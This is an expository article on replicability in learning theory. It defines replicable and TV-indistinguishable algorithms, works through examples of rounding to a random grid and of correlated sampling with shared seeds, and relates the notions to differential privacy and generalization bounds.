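# Replicability as a property of output distributions, and its equivalence to differential privacy and robust statistics

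## Replicating an analysis: samples, seeds and output distributions

A study is replicable if its findings stay the same when someone repeats it on new data. The word has a narrower meaning in learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what algorithms can infer from random samples. There, an algorithm is replicable if two runs on separate samples from the same population almost always give exactly the same output. Researchers began studying this property around 2021 and have since found that it is closely related to differential privacy, a standard for protecting individual records, and through privacy to robust statistics, the study of estimators that stay accurate when someone tampers with part of the data.

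*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) takes its motivation from the laboratory sciences. It cites the biotechnology company Amgen, which replicated only 6 of 53 landmark studies in haematology and oncology, and a survey of 1,500 scientists, 70% of whom had tried and failed to replicate a colleague's finding. Much of that trouble lies in how people select and report results, which no theorem about algorithms will fix. The paper addresses the smaller problem of whether the procedure itself gives stable answers when everybody runs it honestly.

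### What "the same result" could mean

Suppose two teams each pick 1,000 of a city's adults at random and report the share who cycle to work. If the true share is 30%, these estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so one team might report 29.1% and the other 31.2%. Did the second team replicate the first team's result?

Most people would say yes because the numbers are close, which is a sensible answer when the output is a single number. But many analyses produce something else, such as a classifier, a list of suspect genes or a verdict on a drug. Somebody then has to choose a measure of distance between outputs and a cutoff for "close". Closeness is also not transitive, since a third team's result can be close to the second's but not to the first's.

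The stricter reading is that both teams must report the identical output. Anyone can check that without choosing a distance, and whatever the teams go on to compute from their outputs will agree too. The raw sample share rarely passes this test, since two samples of 1,000 contain exactly the same number of cyclists only about 2% of the time. Rounding to the nearest five points helps. With a true share of 30%, both teams now report "30%" about 84% of the time. But if the true share is 32.5%, on the border between "30%" and "35%", the teams agree only about half the time, and more data will not help. Nobody knows the true share beforehand, so no fixed rounding grid is safe. The solution is to make the algorithm itself random by placing the grid at random, with both teams using the same placement.

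If the algorithm makes random choices, replication can have a third meaning. The two teams' outputs must follow nearly the same probability distribution, but the teams may report different results.

### Population, sample and seed

Three things can vary between two runs of an analysis. One is the population, which the theory represents by an input distribution D. Every data point is an independent draw from D. The theory assumes that both teams sample from the same D, though neither team knows what D is. This assumption is generous, because much of what goes wrong in real replications happens because the second laboratory has in effect sampled a different population.

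The sample also varies. One team has S, a list of n draws from D, and the other has S', a fresh list of n draws from D.

A learning algorithm also makes random choices of its own, such as how to shuffle the data, which weights to start from and which subsets to work on. Together these choices make up a string r, the seed. Sharing the seed is easy in practice because, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out, programs already take a random seed and a team can publish it.

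A(S; r) is the output of algorithm A on sample S with seed r, and it is deterministic once S and r are fixed. A(S), with no seed, is the probability distribution of A's outputs on the fixed sample S as r varies. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues, 2023) uses separate terms for the two, "learning rule" for the map from samples to distributions and "learning algorithm" for the map from samples and seeds to outputs.

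Two algorithms can have the same output distribution on every sample and still differ in how often two teams sharing a seed get the same result. Let algorithm COPY ignore its data and output the first bit of the seed. Let algorithm FLIP output the first bit of the seed if its sample contains an even number of cyclists, and the opposite bit if the number is odd. On every sample S, both algorithms output 0 or 1 with probability one half each, so A(S) is the same for both. Suppose two teams run the same algorithm with the same seed on different samples. They always agree if they use COPY, but with FLIP they agree only when their cyclist counts are both even or both odd, which is about half the time.

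Replicability differs from related notions in what stays fixed between runs. An algorithm that gives the same answer when the sample stays fixed and the seed changes is "pseudodeterministic", an older notion from complexity theory that inspired Impagliazzo and colleagues. Replicability instead fixes the seed and changes the sample. If both change, agreement is very hard to guarantee. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, showed that for many learning tasks the probability of agreement is then bounded away from 1, and Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, note that without a shared seed even estimating a mean replicably is impossible.

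Sharing a seed is not cheating in the sense that matters most, because a team can fix the seed before it sees any data, so that the seed carries no information about the sample. Larsen and colleagues note a practical benefit, which is that outsiders can run the algorithm on their own data to check that the original team did not cherry-pick its training set. A dishonest team could still try a thousand seeds and publish the one it liked best, but the mathematics is based on the assumption that nobody does this.

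### Total variation distance

To say that two output distributions are close, one needs a distance between distributions. The usual choice here is total variation (TV) distance. For distributions P and Q it is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

(With infinitely many outcomes, the maximum becomes a supremum.) It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

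Suppose an analysis has three possible verdicts, a, b and c, with probabilities P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on the first team's sample and Q = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) on the second team's. The events "a" and "b" each have a gap of 0.1 between their probabilities under P and Q. The event "a or b" has probability 0.8 under P and 0.6 under Q, a gap of 0.2. No event has a larger gap, so d_TV(P, Q) = 0.2. For a finite list of outcomes, d_TV is also half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

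The TV distance also measures how well an outsider could tell the teams apart. If a fair coin picks P or Q and the outsider sees one verdict drawn from that distribution, the best strategy is to guess P on a or b and Q on c. This succeeds with probability ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.6, which exceeds the ½ from blind guessing by half the TV distance.

TV distance has a second form, and most of the theory of replicability rests on it. A coupling of P and Q is a way to draw a pair (X, Y) together so that X alone follows P and Y alone follows Q. The two draws may depend on each other in any way at all. TV distance is the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling can reach:

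d_TV(P, Q) = min over couplings of Pr[X ≠ Y].

For the three verdicts, the best coupling puts as much probability as it can on the diagonal, where X and Y agree:

| | Y = a | Y = b | Y = c | Total (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = a | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| X = b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| X = c | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total (Q) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The diagonal adds up to 0.8, so X and Y disagree with probability 0.2. No coupling can make this probability smaller, because under any coupling X is in the event "a or b" with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.6. So with probability at least 0.2, X is in the event and Y is not, which means they differ. The same argument works for every event and every pair of distributions, so the probability of disagreement can never be less than the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

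If the two teams instead draw independently, they agree with probability 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.34, so they disagree 66% of the time, although their distributions are only 0.2 apart. Even if both teams drew from P, they would disagree 62% of the time. Close output distributions are therefore not enough to give matching outputs; the teams also have to coordinate their randomness. They could not use the table above directly, because filling it in requires knowing both P and Q, and each team knows only its own distribution. Correlated sampling avoids this problem by letting two parties with a shared seed draw from their own distributions without communicating, though they may disagree somewhat more often than they would using the table.

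### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also compares output distributions, but it changes the data in a different way. Call two datasets S and S' neighbours if they differ in one record. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S' and every event E,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S') ∈ E] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, nobody can learn much from the output about what a particular person's record contained. The guarantee is called "pure" when δ = 0 and "approximate" when δ > 0.

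An old survey technique illustrates differential privacy. An interviewer asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A respondent therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if that is the true answer and 1/4 if it is not. Changing one person's true answer changes the probability of any set of replies by at most a factor of 3, so the survey is (ln 3, 0)-differentially private, with ε about 1.1. The interviewer can still estimate the fraction p of people who have the trait, because the expected share of "yes" replies is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% of replies are "yes", the estimate of p is about 30%.

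A meaningful differential privacy guarantee needs δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. An algorithm that picks one record at random and publishes it exposes someone completely on every run. Yet it is (0, 1/n)-differentially private, because changing one record shifts the output distribution by at most 1/n in TV distance.

With ε = 0 the condition reduces to a TV distance of at most δ between neighbours, which makes privacy look related to replicability. *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) explains why, at first sight, neither property implies the other. Privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, with no assumption about where the data came from, whereas replicability concerns only samples from a common population. But privacy covers a change in only one record, and a replicating team replaces all of them. Changing S into S' one record at a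 time does not directly extend the privacy guarantee to replicability, because the factor e^ε compounds at each step. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 records it grows to e^100, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

### Tasks, learning and VC dimension

Stability alone is easy to achieve. An algorithm that ignores its data and always answers "30%" is perfectly replicable and perfectly private. The interesting question is whether an algorithm can be both stable and correct, and answering it requires a definition of correctness.

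Bun and colleagues define a statistical task broadly, as a family of input distributions D, each with a set G_D of outputs that count as good. An algorithm solves the task with failure probability β if, for every D in the family, its output is in G_D with probability at least 1 − β. Its sample complexity is the number of data points it needs. In the cycling survey, G_D might be all numbers within three percentage points of the true share. By a standard bound, about 2,050 respondents are then enough for β = 0.05.

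Theorists most often study classification from labelled examples, in a model called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Let H be a class of candidate classifiers, each assigning 0 or 1 to every possible input. An unknown member f of H supplies the labels. The learner sees random inputs with their labels and must output a classifier h. The learner is (α, β)-accurate if, with probability at least 1 − β, h disagrees with f on at most a fraction α of the population. This is the "realizable" setting. In the "agnostic" setting, no member of H has to fit the labels perfectly, and the learner's error must be within α of the best member's error.

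The amount of data needed to learn H depends on its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that members of H can label in every possible way. Classifiers of the form "1 for everyone older than t" have VC dimension 1, because no t gives 1 to the younger of two people and 0 to the older. Without any stability requirement, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Larsen and colleagues recount that the best possible sample complexity in the realizable setting is proportional to (VC(H) + log(1/β))/α.

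### Where the subject came from

Two groups independently arrived at nearly the same definition. One group, Impagliazzo, Lei and Sorrell, defined the property for its own sake, as a standard for trustworthy data analysis, in the 2021 workshop paper *Reproducibility in Learning*. The 2022 paper of the same title, with Toniann Pitassi as an additional author, developed it into a theory.

The other group, Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2021), needed the property as a tool in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, where they wanted to protect people who each contribute many records instead of one. In their approach, each user runs a learner on his or her own records, and a private voting procedure picks the most common answer. This works only if most users get the same answer. With earlier learners, the probability of this shrank exponentially as the class grew more complex, so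 Ghazi and colleagues let the users share random bits. They called the property pseudo-global stability: for most seeds r there is one classifier h_r, which may depend on D, that the algorithm outputs on most samples. Apart from details about accuracy, this is replicability with two parameters instead of one, and Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that the definitions are equivalent up to polynomial factors in those parameters.

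"Reproducible" in the earliest papers and "replicable" in later ones refer to the same mathematical property. Impagliazzo and colleagues first called it "reproducibility", and later added a footnote regretting the name. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's current guidance, "reproducibility" means getting the same result from the same data, while "replicability" covers new data. Bun and colleagues switched to "replicability" in 2023, and others have followed.

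## Two definitions of replicability: identical outputs and close output distributions

The strict reading of replication, identical outputs, and the looser one, close output distributions, both have formal definitions. Let S and S' be independent samples of n data points each from an input distribution D. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every D,

Pr[A(S; r) ≠ A(S'; r)] ≤ ρ,

where the probability is over S, S' and the seed r. It is ρ-TV-indistinguishable if, for every D,

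E[d_TV(A(S), A(S'))] ≤ ρ,

where the expectation is over S and S' only.

Impagliazzo and colleagues introduced the condition on identical outputs, and Kalavasis and colleagues introduced the condition on output distributions. In both, ρ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller is better, but ρ measures something different in each. If an algorithm is 0.05-replicable, two teams with a shared seed get different outputs at most 5% of the time. If it is 0.05-TV-indistinguishable, an outsider who sees one output can tell which team it came from with an average probability of at most 52.5%, but the teams may get different outputs every time.

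### The quantifiers

"For every D" means that the same algorithm has to be stable on all populations. Suppose an algorithm reports whether more than half of 1,000 coin tosses came up heads. Two teams will almost always agree if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but only about half the time if it is fair. The definition has to hold for the fair coin too, so ρ is about ½ for this algorithm.

The worst population may even be one with no correct answer. Impagliazzo and colleagues study how to tell a coin that lands heads with probability ½ − τ from one that lands heads with probability ½ + τ. Coins in between have no correct answer, but a replicable algorithm must still give two teams the same answer on them. Some later work relaxes this requirement. Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, requires replicability only on populations whose labels some classifier in the class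 fits perfectly. He also studies an easier version in which the designer knows how the inputs are distributed, but not how they are labelled, and can tailor the algorithm to that distribution.

The samples are random and independent, so neither definition has to hold for every possible pair of datasets. A fair coin could land heads 1,000 times in a row for one team and tails 1,000 times for the other. No useful algorithm would give these teams the same estimate, but such pairs are so rare that they hardly affect ρ.

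In the definition of replicability, the teams share one seed, drawn independently of both samples. The probability of disagreement is then an average over seeds, and for some seeds it can be much higher than ρ. If a team publishes one of those seeds, replications will fail often even though the algorithm meets its guarantee. The TV condition also bounds an average, in this case over pairs of samples. An expected distance of 0.05 could mean a distance of 0.05 for every pair, or a distance of 1 for 5% of pairs and 0 for the rest.

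Zhang specifies that two classifiers count as identical only if they agree on every input, including inputs with probability zero under D.

### Rounding a coin's bias to a random grid

Suppose two teams want to estimate a coin's bias, its probability of heads. They can use the following algorithm, a version of one that Impagliazzo and colleagues use to estimate the population average of any quantity between 0 and 1.

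1. Toss the coin n times and compute p̂, the share of heads.
2. Use the seed to pick an offset u uniformly between 0 and w, and place grid points at u and at every multiple of w above and below it.
3. Report the grid point nearest to p̂.

Let w = 0.1, and suppose the first team sees 50.4% heads and the second sees 49.7%. If u = 0.03, the nearby grid points are 0.43 and 0.53, with the border between them at 0.48. Both teams' estimates are above the border, so both report 0.53. If u = 0.05, the grid points are 0.45 and 0.55, and the border is at 0.50, so the first team reports 0.55 and the second reports 0.45.

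To find the output distribution A(S), fix the tosses and let only the offset vary. The nearest grid point is always within w/2 of p̂, and since the offset is uniform, every position in that range is equally likely. So A(S) is the uniform distribution on the interval from p̂ − w/2 to p̂ + w/2. The other team's A(S') is uniform on an interval of the same width around p̂'. The event with the largest gap in probability is the part of one interval that sticks out beyond the other, so

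d_TV(A(S), A(S')) = |p̂ − p̂'|/w, capped at 1.

For the two teams above this is 0.007/0.1 = 0.07.

With a shared offset, the teams disagree exactly when a border falls between p̂ and p̂'. Borders are w apart and their position is uniform, so this happens with probability |p̂ − p̂'|/w, capped at 1. This equals the TV distance, which is the lowest probability of disagreement any coupling can achieve. If each team picks its own offset, their outputs are independent draws from continuous distributions and agree with probability zero. On a real computer, which stores finitely many digits, the outputs could agree, but almost never would.

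It remains to average over the tosses. For a fair coin, p̂ − p̂' is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(2n), and the average absolute value of such a variable is 1/√(πn). This gives

ρ ≈ 1/(w√(πn)).

With w = 0.1 and 10,000 tosses per team, ρ is about 0.056. Reducing ρ to 0.01 takes n = 1/(πw²ρ²), or about 318,000 tosses per team.

These figures are for a fair coin, but the definition covers every coin. Other coins give a smaller ρ because their shares of heads vary less. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, ρ is about 0.034 with 10,000 tosses. A cruder calculation, which doesn't use the normal approximation, shows that ρ is at most 1/(w√(2n)) for every coin, or 0.071 with 10,000 tosses.

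Rounding makes the answer less accurate. The raw share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin has a standard error of 0.005, while the rounded answer has a typical error of about 0.029, nearly all of it from the rounding. A finer grid reduces that error but makes it more likely that a border separates the raw shares from two runs. Halving w doubles ρ, and bringing ρ back down takes four times as many tosses. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this inverse-square dependence of the number of tosses on accuracy and ρ.

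### Same output distributions, different agreement

A simpler algorithm computes p̂, uses the seed to draw a number uniformly between −w/2 and w/2, and reports the sum. On every sample S, its output is uniform on the interval from p̂ − w/2 to p̂ + w/2, exactly as with the grid. But two teams that share the seed add the same noise to their own values of p̂, so their outputs match only if both saw exactly the same number of heads. The probability of this is about 0.56% when each team tosses a fair coin 10,000 times.

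| 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, w = 0.1 | Expected TV distance | Disagreement with a shared seed | Disagreement with separate seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to a random grid | 0.056 | 5.6% | 100% |
| Add random noise | 0.056 | 99.4% | 100% |

TV-indistinguishability is a property of the map from samples to output distributions, so ρ can be calculated from A(S) for every S without reference to the seed. Replicability also depends on how the program turns its seed into an output. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that this makes replicability unusual, since differential privacy and the other standard notions of stability depend only on the map. A proof about output distributions therefore does not establish that the code is replicable. For example, a programmer could replace the grid with added noise and destroy replicability without changing any output distribution.

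TV-indistinguishability is also looser because the coupling behind the TV distance may differ for each pair of samples, whereas a shared seed is a single coupling that has to work for all pairs. No coupling can bring the probability of disagreement below the TV distance, so every ρ-replicable algorithm is ρ-TV-indistinguishable. The noise algorithm shows that the converse fails for a given program, but under mild conditions one can re-implement a ρ-TV-indistinguishable algorithm to be replicable with a parameter of at most 2ρ.

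Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that teams sharing the whole seed are at least as likely to agree as teams sharing only part of it. They considered algorithms with a public random string, which the teams share, and a private one, which each team draws for itself. For a fixed public string, let q_R be the vector of output probabilities, over random samples, when the private string is R. If the teams also share R, their probability of agreeing is the average of q_R · q_R, the squared length of the vector. If each team draws its own private string, the probability is the average of q_R · q_R' over independent R and R'. This equals the squared length of the average vector, which is never larger than the average squared length.

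Replicability is also easier to check by experiment. A tester can run the program on many pairs of fresh samples from a population, with a new shared seed for each pair, and count the mismatches. A thousand pairs are enough to distinguish a mismatch rate of 5.6% from one of 99.4%. The test covers only populations the tester can sample, so "for every D" still needs a proof. Estimating TV distance is harder even for one population, because a single output from each team gives almost no information about the output distributions. In the coin example, the two outputs would differ every time under either algorithm.

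### One reference distribution for each population

TV-indistinguishability compares two teams with each other. An equivalent form compares each team with a fixed reference. For every D there must be a distribution P_D over outputs such that

E[d_TV(A(S), P_D)] ≤ ρ,

where the expectation is over S. P_D may depend on the population but not on the sample. Nobody has to know it, and the algorithm never uses it.

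Kalavasis and colleagues show that the two forms are equivalent up to a factor of 2 in ρ. Suppose A is ρ-TV-indistinguishable, and let P_D be the average of A(S') over all samples S', which is the distribution of outputs when both the sample and the seed are random. The distance from A(S) to this average is at most the average distance from A(S) to A(S'), so A(S) is within ρ of P_D on average. In the other direction, if A(S) is within ρ of P_D on average, then A(S) and A(S') are within 2ρ of each other on average, by the triangle inequality.

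For the coin, a natural reference is the uniform distribution of width w around the true bias. With 10,000 tosses, the expected TV distance between a team's output distribution and this reference is about 0.040, compared with 0.056 between the two teams' output distributions. A team's output is therefore almost a draw from a distribution that does not depend on its tosses. Perfect generalization also compares the output distribution with a reference, but uses (ε, δ)-closeness instead of TV distance.

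Replicability can also be defined by giving each seed a reference output, which teams using a good seed report with high probability. For the coin, the reference output is the grid point nearest to the true bias, and a seed is bad if it puts a border close to that bias. With w = 0.1, 80% of offsets leave no border within 0.01 of the true bias, and a team with 10,000 tosses of a fair coin then reports the reference output at least 97% of the time. If a border falls exactly on the true bias, each team is about equally likely to report either of two grid points. Impagliazzo and colleagues give general conversions in both directions. If all but a fraction ν of seeds have an output that appears with probability at least 1 − η, then two teams disagree with probability at most 2η + ν. Conversely, a ρ-replicable algorithm has such outputs with η = ρ/ν, for any ν between ρ and 1.

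### Changing one record instead of all of them

An older condition also bounds TV distance, but only between outputs on datasets that differ in one record. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, call an algorithm ε-TV-stable if d_TV(A(S), A(S')) ≤ ε for every such pair of datasets. They were studying false discoveries that arise when analysts choose each new question after seeing earlier answers from the same data, and showed that TV stability keeps the answers accurate on average. If each answer is ε-TV-stable, a series of k answers is kε-TV-stable, so the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of questions.

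TV stability is easy to achieve by running any learner on a random subsample of m of the n records. Changing one record matters only if the subsample contains it, which has probability m/n, so the result is (m/n)-TV-stable. For example, a learner that needs 500 examples becomes 0.01-TV-stable when it runs on a random 500 of 50,000 records. Kalavasis and colleagues note that every class with finite VC dimension therefore has a TV-stable learner. This method does not give differential privacy, which needs δ well below 1/n, because m/n is never that small.

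TV stability also doesn't make two teams' output distributions close in general. With m = 1 and n = 1,000, the algorithm that publishes one random record is 0.001-TV-stable. But two samples of 1,000 from a city of a million people have about one person in common, so the teams' output distributions are almost disjoint, with a TV distance of about 0.999.

As with differential privacy, changing one record at a time does not give a useful bound for a fresh sample. In the coin example with 10,000 tosses, changing one toss moves p̂ by 0.0001 and the output distribution by 0.001 in TV distance. Adding up 10,000 such changes gives a bound of 10, but TV distance cannot exceed 1. The actual distance averages 0.056, because changes from heads to tails mostly cancel changes from tails to heads. A proof of TV-indistinguishability has to use this cancellation, which relies on the assumption that both samples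 come from the same population.

### Stable learners generalize

A classifier generalizes if its error rate on the training sample is close to its error rate on the population. The law of large numbers implies this for a classifier chosen before anyone saw the data. But a trained classifier depends on the sample and may have memorized it. TV-indistinguishability limits memorization because the output distribution is close to P_D, which does not depend on the sample.

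Let L(h) be the probability that classifier h mislabels a random example from the population, and L̂(h) the share of the training sample that it mislabels. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if A is ρ-TV-indistinguishable then, with probability at least 1 − δ − 4√ρ over the sample,

|E[L(h)] − E[L̂(h)]| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + √ρ,

where both expectations are over h drawn from A(S), and δ is any number between 0 and 1. The proof replaces A(S) by P_D in both expectations. Each replacement costs at most the TV distance between the two, which is small for most samples because it is small on average. What remains is a comparison between the sample and the population for a distribution over classifiers that was fixed in advance, and standard bounds for averages of independent data points apply.

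The bound does not depend on the VC dimension, so the same guarantee holds whether the learner chooses among ten classifiers or infinitely many. For rich classes, though, finding a TV-indistinguishable learner may take far more data or be impossible.

The bound is useful only when ρ is small. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0001, the two error rates are within about 0.024 of each other with probability at least 91%. With ρ = 0.01, they are within 0.114 with probability at least 55%, and for ρ of 1/16 or more the bound gives no guarantee.

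Much of this weakness comes from averaging over h, whereas a team publishes a single classifier. For a ρ-replicable learner, Impagliazzo and colleagues had already proved that the published classifier satisfies L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − ρ − δ. They consider a second run with the same seed on a fresh sample. The resulting classifier is independent of the original training data, so the usual bound applies to it, and it is identical to the published classifier with probability at least 1 − ρ. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the population error exceeds the training error by at most 0.012 with probability at least 94%. The argument also works for TV-indistinguishable learners, with a draw from P_D in place of the second run.

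Impagliazzo and colleagues use the same idea to justify asking many questions of one dataset. Suppose an analyst asks m questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and a ρ-replicable procedure answers each one. The distribution of the record of questions and answers is within TV distance (m − 1)ρ of the distribution that would result from using a fresh sample for every question. For 20 questions and ρ = 0.001, the bound is 0.019.

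### Replicable and wrong

Replicability does not guarantee correctness. An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly replicable. It also generalizes, since its error rate is about the same on the sample and the population, but that rate may be about 50%. Zhang's definition of a valid learner therefore separately bounds the probability of an inaccurate classifier and the probability of disagreement.

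Adding a weak accuracy requirement does not rule out learners that mostly ignore their data. Kalavasis and colleagues describe one that usually outputs a fixed classifier and otherwise learns from the data. If it outputs the fixed classifier 95% of the time, it is 0.05-TV-indistinguishable, and it still finds a good classifier in most of the remaining runs. A theorem about replicable learning is therefore meaningful only if it requires a success rate too high for such a learner to reach.

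Replicable algorithms can also repeat their mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) separates errors caused by the sample from errors caused by the seed. In the first case, the sample is unrepresentative for a particular input, and the algorithm mislabels that input under most seeds. In the second, the sample is fine and a different seed would probably have given the right label. If two teams share a seed and use a replicable algorithm, an error caused by the seed will usually appear in both teams' classifiers, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the label is right.

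Both teams' data can have the same bias. In the survey of a city where 30% of adults cycle to work, suppose both teams telephone people at random and cyclists are twice as likely as others to answer. The teams are then sampling from a population that is 46% cyclists, which is D in the theory. Both will report something near 46%, and more data will make them agree more reliably on this wrong number. If only one team's method is biased, replication can fail even when the algorithm is replicable. With a grid of width 0.1, for example, populations with true shares of 50% and 52% produce different answers for 20% of offsets, however large the samples.

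Finally, the definitions apply to an analysis that is already specified. Bun and colleagues say that the algorithm A should capture the whole process of data analysis. If a team runs 20 analyses and reports the most striking one, A includes all 20 and the rule for choosing among them. The definition can cover this case when the rule is explicit. If each analysis is 0.01-replicable, all 20 outputs match with probability at least 80%, and a fixed rule applied to matching outputs makes the same choice. But researchers who look at the data and then decide what to test usually have not written down such a rule. The second team receives only the reported analysis, and a proof that this analysis is replicable does not cover how the first team chose it.

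## How a shared seed turns close distributions into identical outputs

Replicability and TV-indistinguishability are equivalent, up to a factor of 2 in ρ, for anyone who is free to rewrite the program. Getting from identical outputs to close distributions needs no rewriting. Let A be ρ-replicable, and fix two samples S and S'. The shared seed r is one particular coupling of A(S) and A(S'), so

d_TV(A(S), A(S')) ≤ Pr_r[A(S; r) ≠ A(S'; r)].

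The average of the right side over S and S' is at most ρ, so A is ρ-TV-indistinguishable. This holds for any kind of data and output.

The other direction takes a construction, and correlated sampling provides it.

### Correlated sampling, step by step

Kalavasis and colleagues use a method from *Pairwise optimal coupling of multiple random variables* (Angel and Spinka, 2019). The method is easiest to follow when there are finitely many possible outputs, say k. The seed is then an infinite list of random points. Each point has a candidate, chosen uniformly from the k outputs; a height, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1; and a time, which is its position in the list. Each team does the following.

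1. Work out the probability that its own distribution gives to each output.
2. Go through the shared points in order of time.
3. Stop at the first point whose height is below the team's own probability for that candidate, and output the candidate.

Each team's output follows that team's own distribution. If the distribution is P, any given point has candidate x with probability 1/k and then passes the test with probability P(x), so a team that reaches the point accepts x there with probability P(x)/k. This is proportional to P(x), so the first accepted candidate is x with probability P(x). A team looks at k points on average.

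Suppose there are three verdicts, a, b and c, and the teams' distributions are P = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). One seed might begin like this:

| Time | Candidate | Height | First team (P) | Second team (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.62 | skips | skips |
| 2 | b | 0.41 | outputs b | skips |
| 3 | b | 0.77 | finished | skips |
| 4 | a | 0.30 | finished | outputs a |

The teams disagree here because the height at time 2 was below P(b) = 0.5 but above Q(b) = 0.25. If the height at time 2 had been 0.2, both would have output b.

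To bound the probability of disagreement, ignore the points that both teams skip, and look at the first point that at least one team accepts. If both accept it, they agree. The points fall uniformly, so the probability of this is the area below both probability curves divided by the area below at least one of them. For each output, the larger and the smaller of the two probabilities add up to P(x) + Q(x) and differ by |P(x) − Q(x)|. Summed over all outputs, these come to 2 and 2d, where d is the TV distance. The area below at least one curve is therefore 1 + d, and the area below both is 1 − d. So the teams agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), which means that

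Pr[disagreement] ≤ 1 − (1 − d)/(1 + d) = 2d/(1 + d).

In the example, where d = 0.25, the two areas are 0.75 and 1.25, so the probability of disagreement is at most 0.4. The exact probability is 0.35, because the teams can also stop at different points that have the same candidate. With probability 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, the first point that either team takes has candidate b and a height between 0.25 and 0.5. The first team takes it, while the second team continues and then picks b with probability 0.25. This adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the probability of agreement. The teams could reduce the probability of disagreement to 0.25 if they could see each other's distributions, and it would be 0.625 if they drew independently.

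With infinitely many outputs, a team can't choose candidates uniformly from a list, and a probability density can be larger than 1. For this case, Angel and Spinka use a Poisson process, which scatters points at random over outputs, heights from 0 upwards, and time, with independent numbers of points in separate regions. The area under a density curve is always 1, so points below a team's curve appear at an average rate of one per unit of time, and there is a first one. The same argument about areas applies. If the outputs are continuous, two different points never have the same candidate, so the probability of disagreement is exactly 2d/(1 + d).

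Angel and Spinka also describe a method for countably many outputs that uses only one random number per output. The seed gives each output x a number E_x drawn from an exponential distribution, and each team picks the output with the smallest E_x/P(x), using its own probabilities P(x). The worst-case bound is the same, and in the example with three verdicts this method also gives 0.35.

### From two distributions to a replicable program

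Let A be ρ-TV-indistinguishable. Define a program A' that computes the output distribution A(S) and samples from it using the shared points. A' has the same output distribution as A on every sample, so it is as accurate as A and needs no extra data. For two given samples S and S' with d = d_TV(A(S), A(S')), the teams disagree with probability at most F(d), where F(x) = 2x/(1 + x).

It remains to average over the samples. F is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of F(d) is at most F of the average d. For instance, if d is 0 for half the pairs of samples and 0.5 for the other half, F(d) averages 0.33, while F(0.25) = 0.4. The average d is at most ρ and F is increasing, so A' is replicable with parameter

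2ρ/(1 + ρ).

For ρ = 0.05 this is about 0.095. Two runs of the algorithm that adds random noise to a coin's share of heads disagreed 99.4% of the time before, and now disagree at most 10.6% of the time. Rounding to a random grid does better, at 5.6%. The general method is also often slow, because a team has to know the probabilities of the algorithm's possible outputs and may have to go through a great many points.

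### Whether a better method could exist

Because a shared seed has to work for every pair of distributions at once, it can't always achieve the minimum probability of disagreement, d. In an example from Angel and Spinka, three teams have the uniform distributions on {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, so each pair is at TV distance ½. No output is possible for all three teams, so at least two of the three pairs disagree every time. The three probabilities of disagreement therefore add up to at least 2, and at least one of them is 2/3 or more. The bound 2d/(1 + d) is also 2/3 when d = ½, so no method can improve on it there.

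Angel and Spinka prove the same for d = 1/n with any whole number n, and they show that no valid bound can be lower than 2d/(1 + d) at some distances without being higher at others. They left open whether 2d/(1 + d) is the best possible value at each distance.

*The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) had already all but settled the question by showing that, for every d, there are pairs of distributions at distance at most d on which no method can make the probability of disagreement noticeably lower than 2d/(1 + d). The proof uses an easier problem, in which two parties each hold a random subset of n items and must each name an item they hold. Each subset includes each item independently with probability p = 1 − d. The parties do best by agreeing on a ranking beforehand and each naming the highest-ranked item they hold. They both name item i if they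 both hold it and neither holds any item ranked above it, which has probability p²(1 − p)^(2(i−1)). Summing over i shows that they agree with probability at most p/(2 − p) = (1 − d)/(1 + d). When n is large, the uniform distributions on the two subsets are at a TV distance of about d, so correlated sampling can't do better either.

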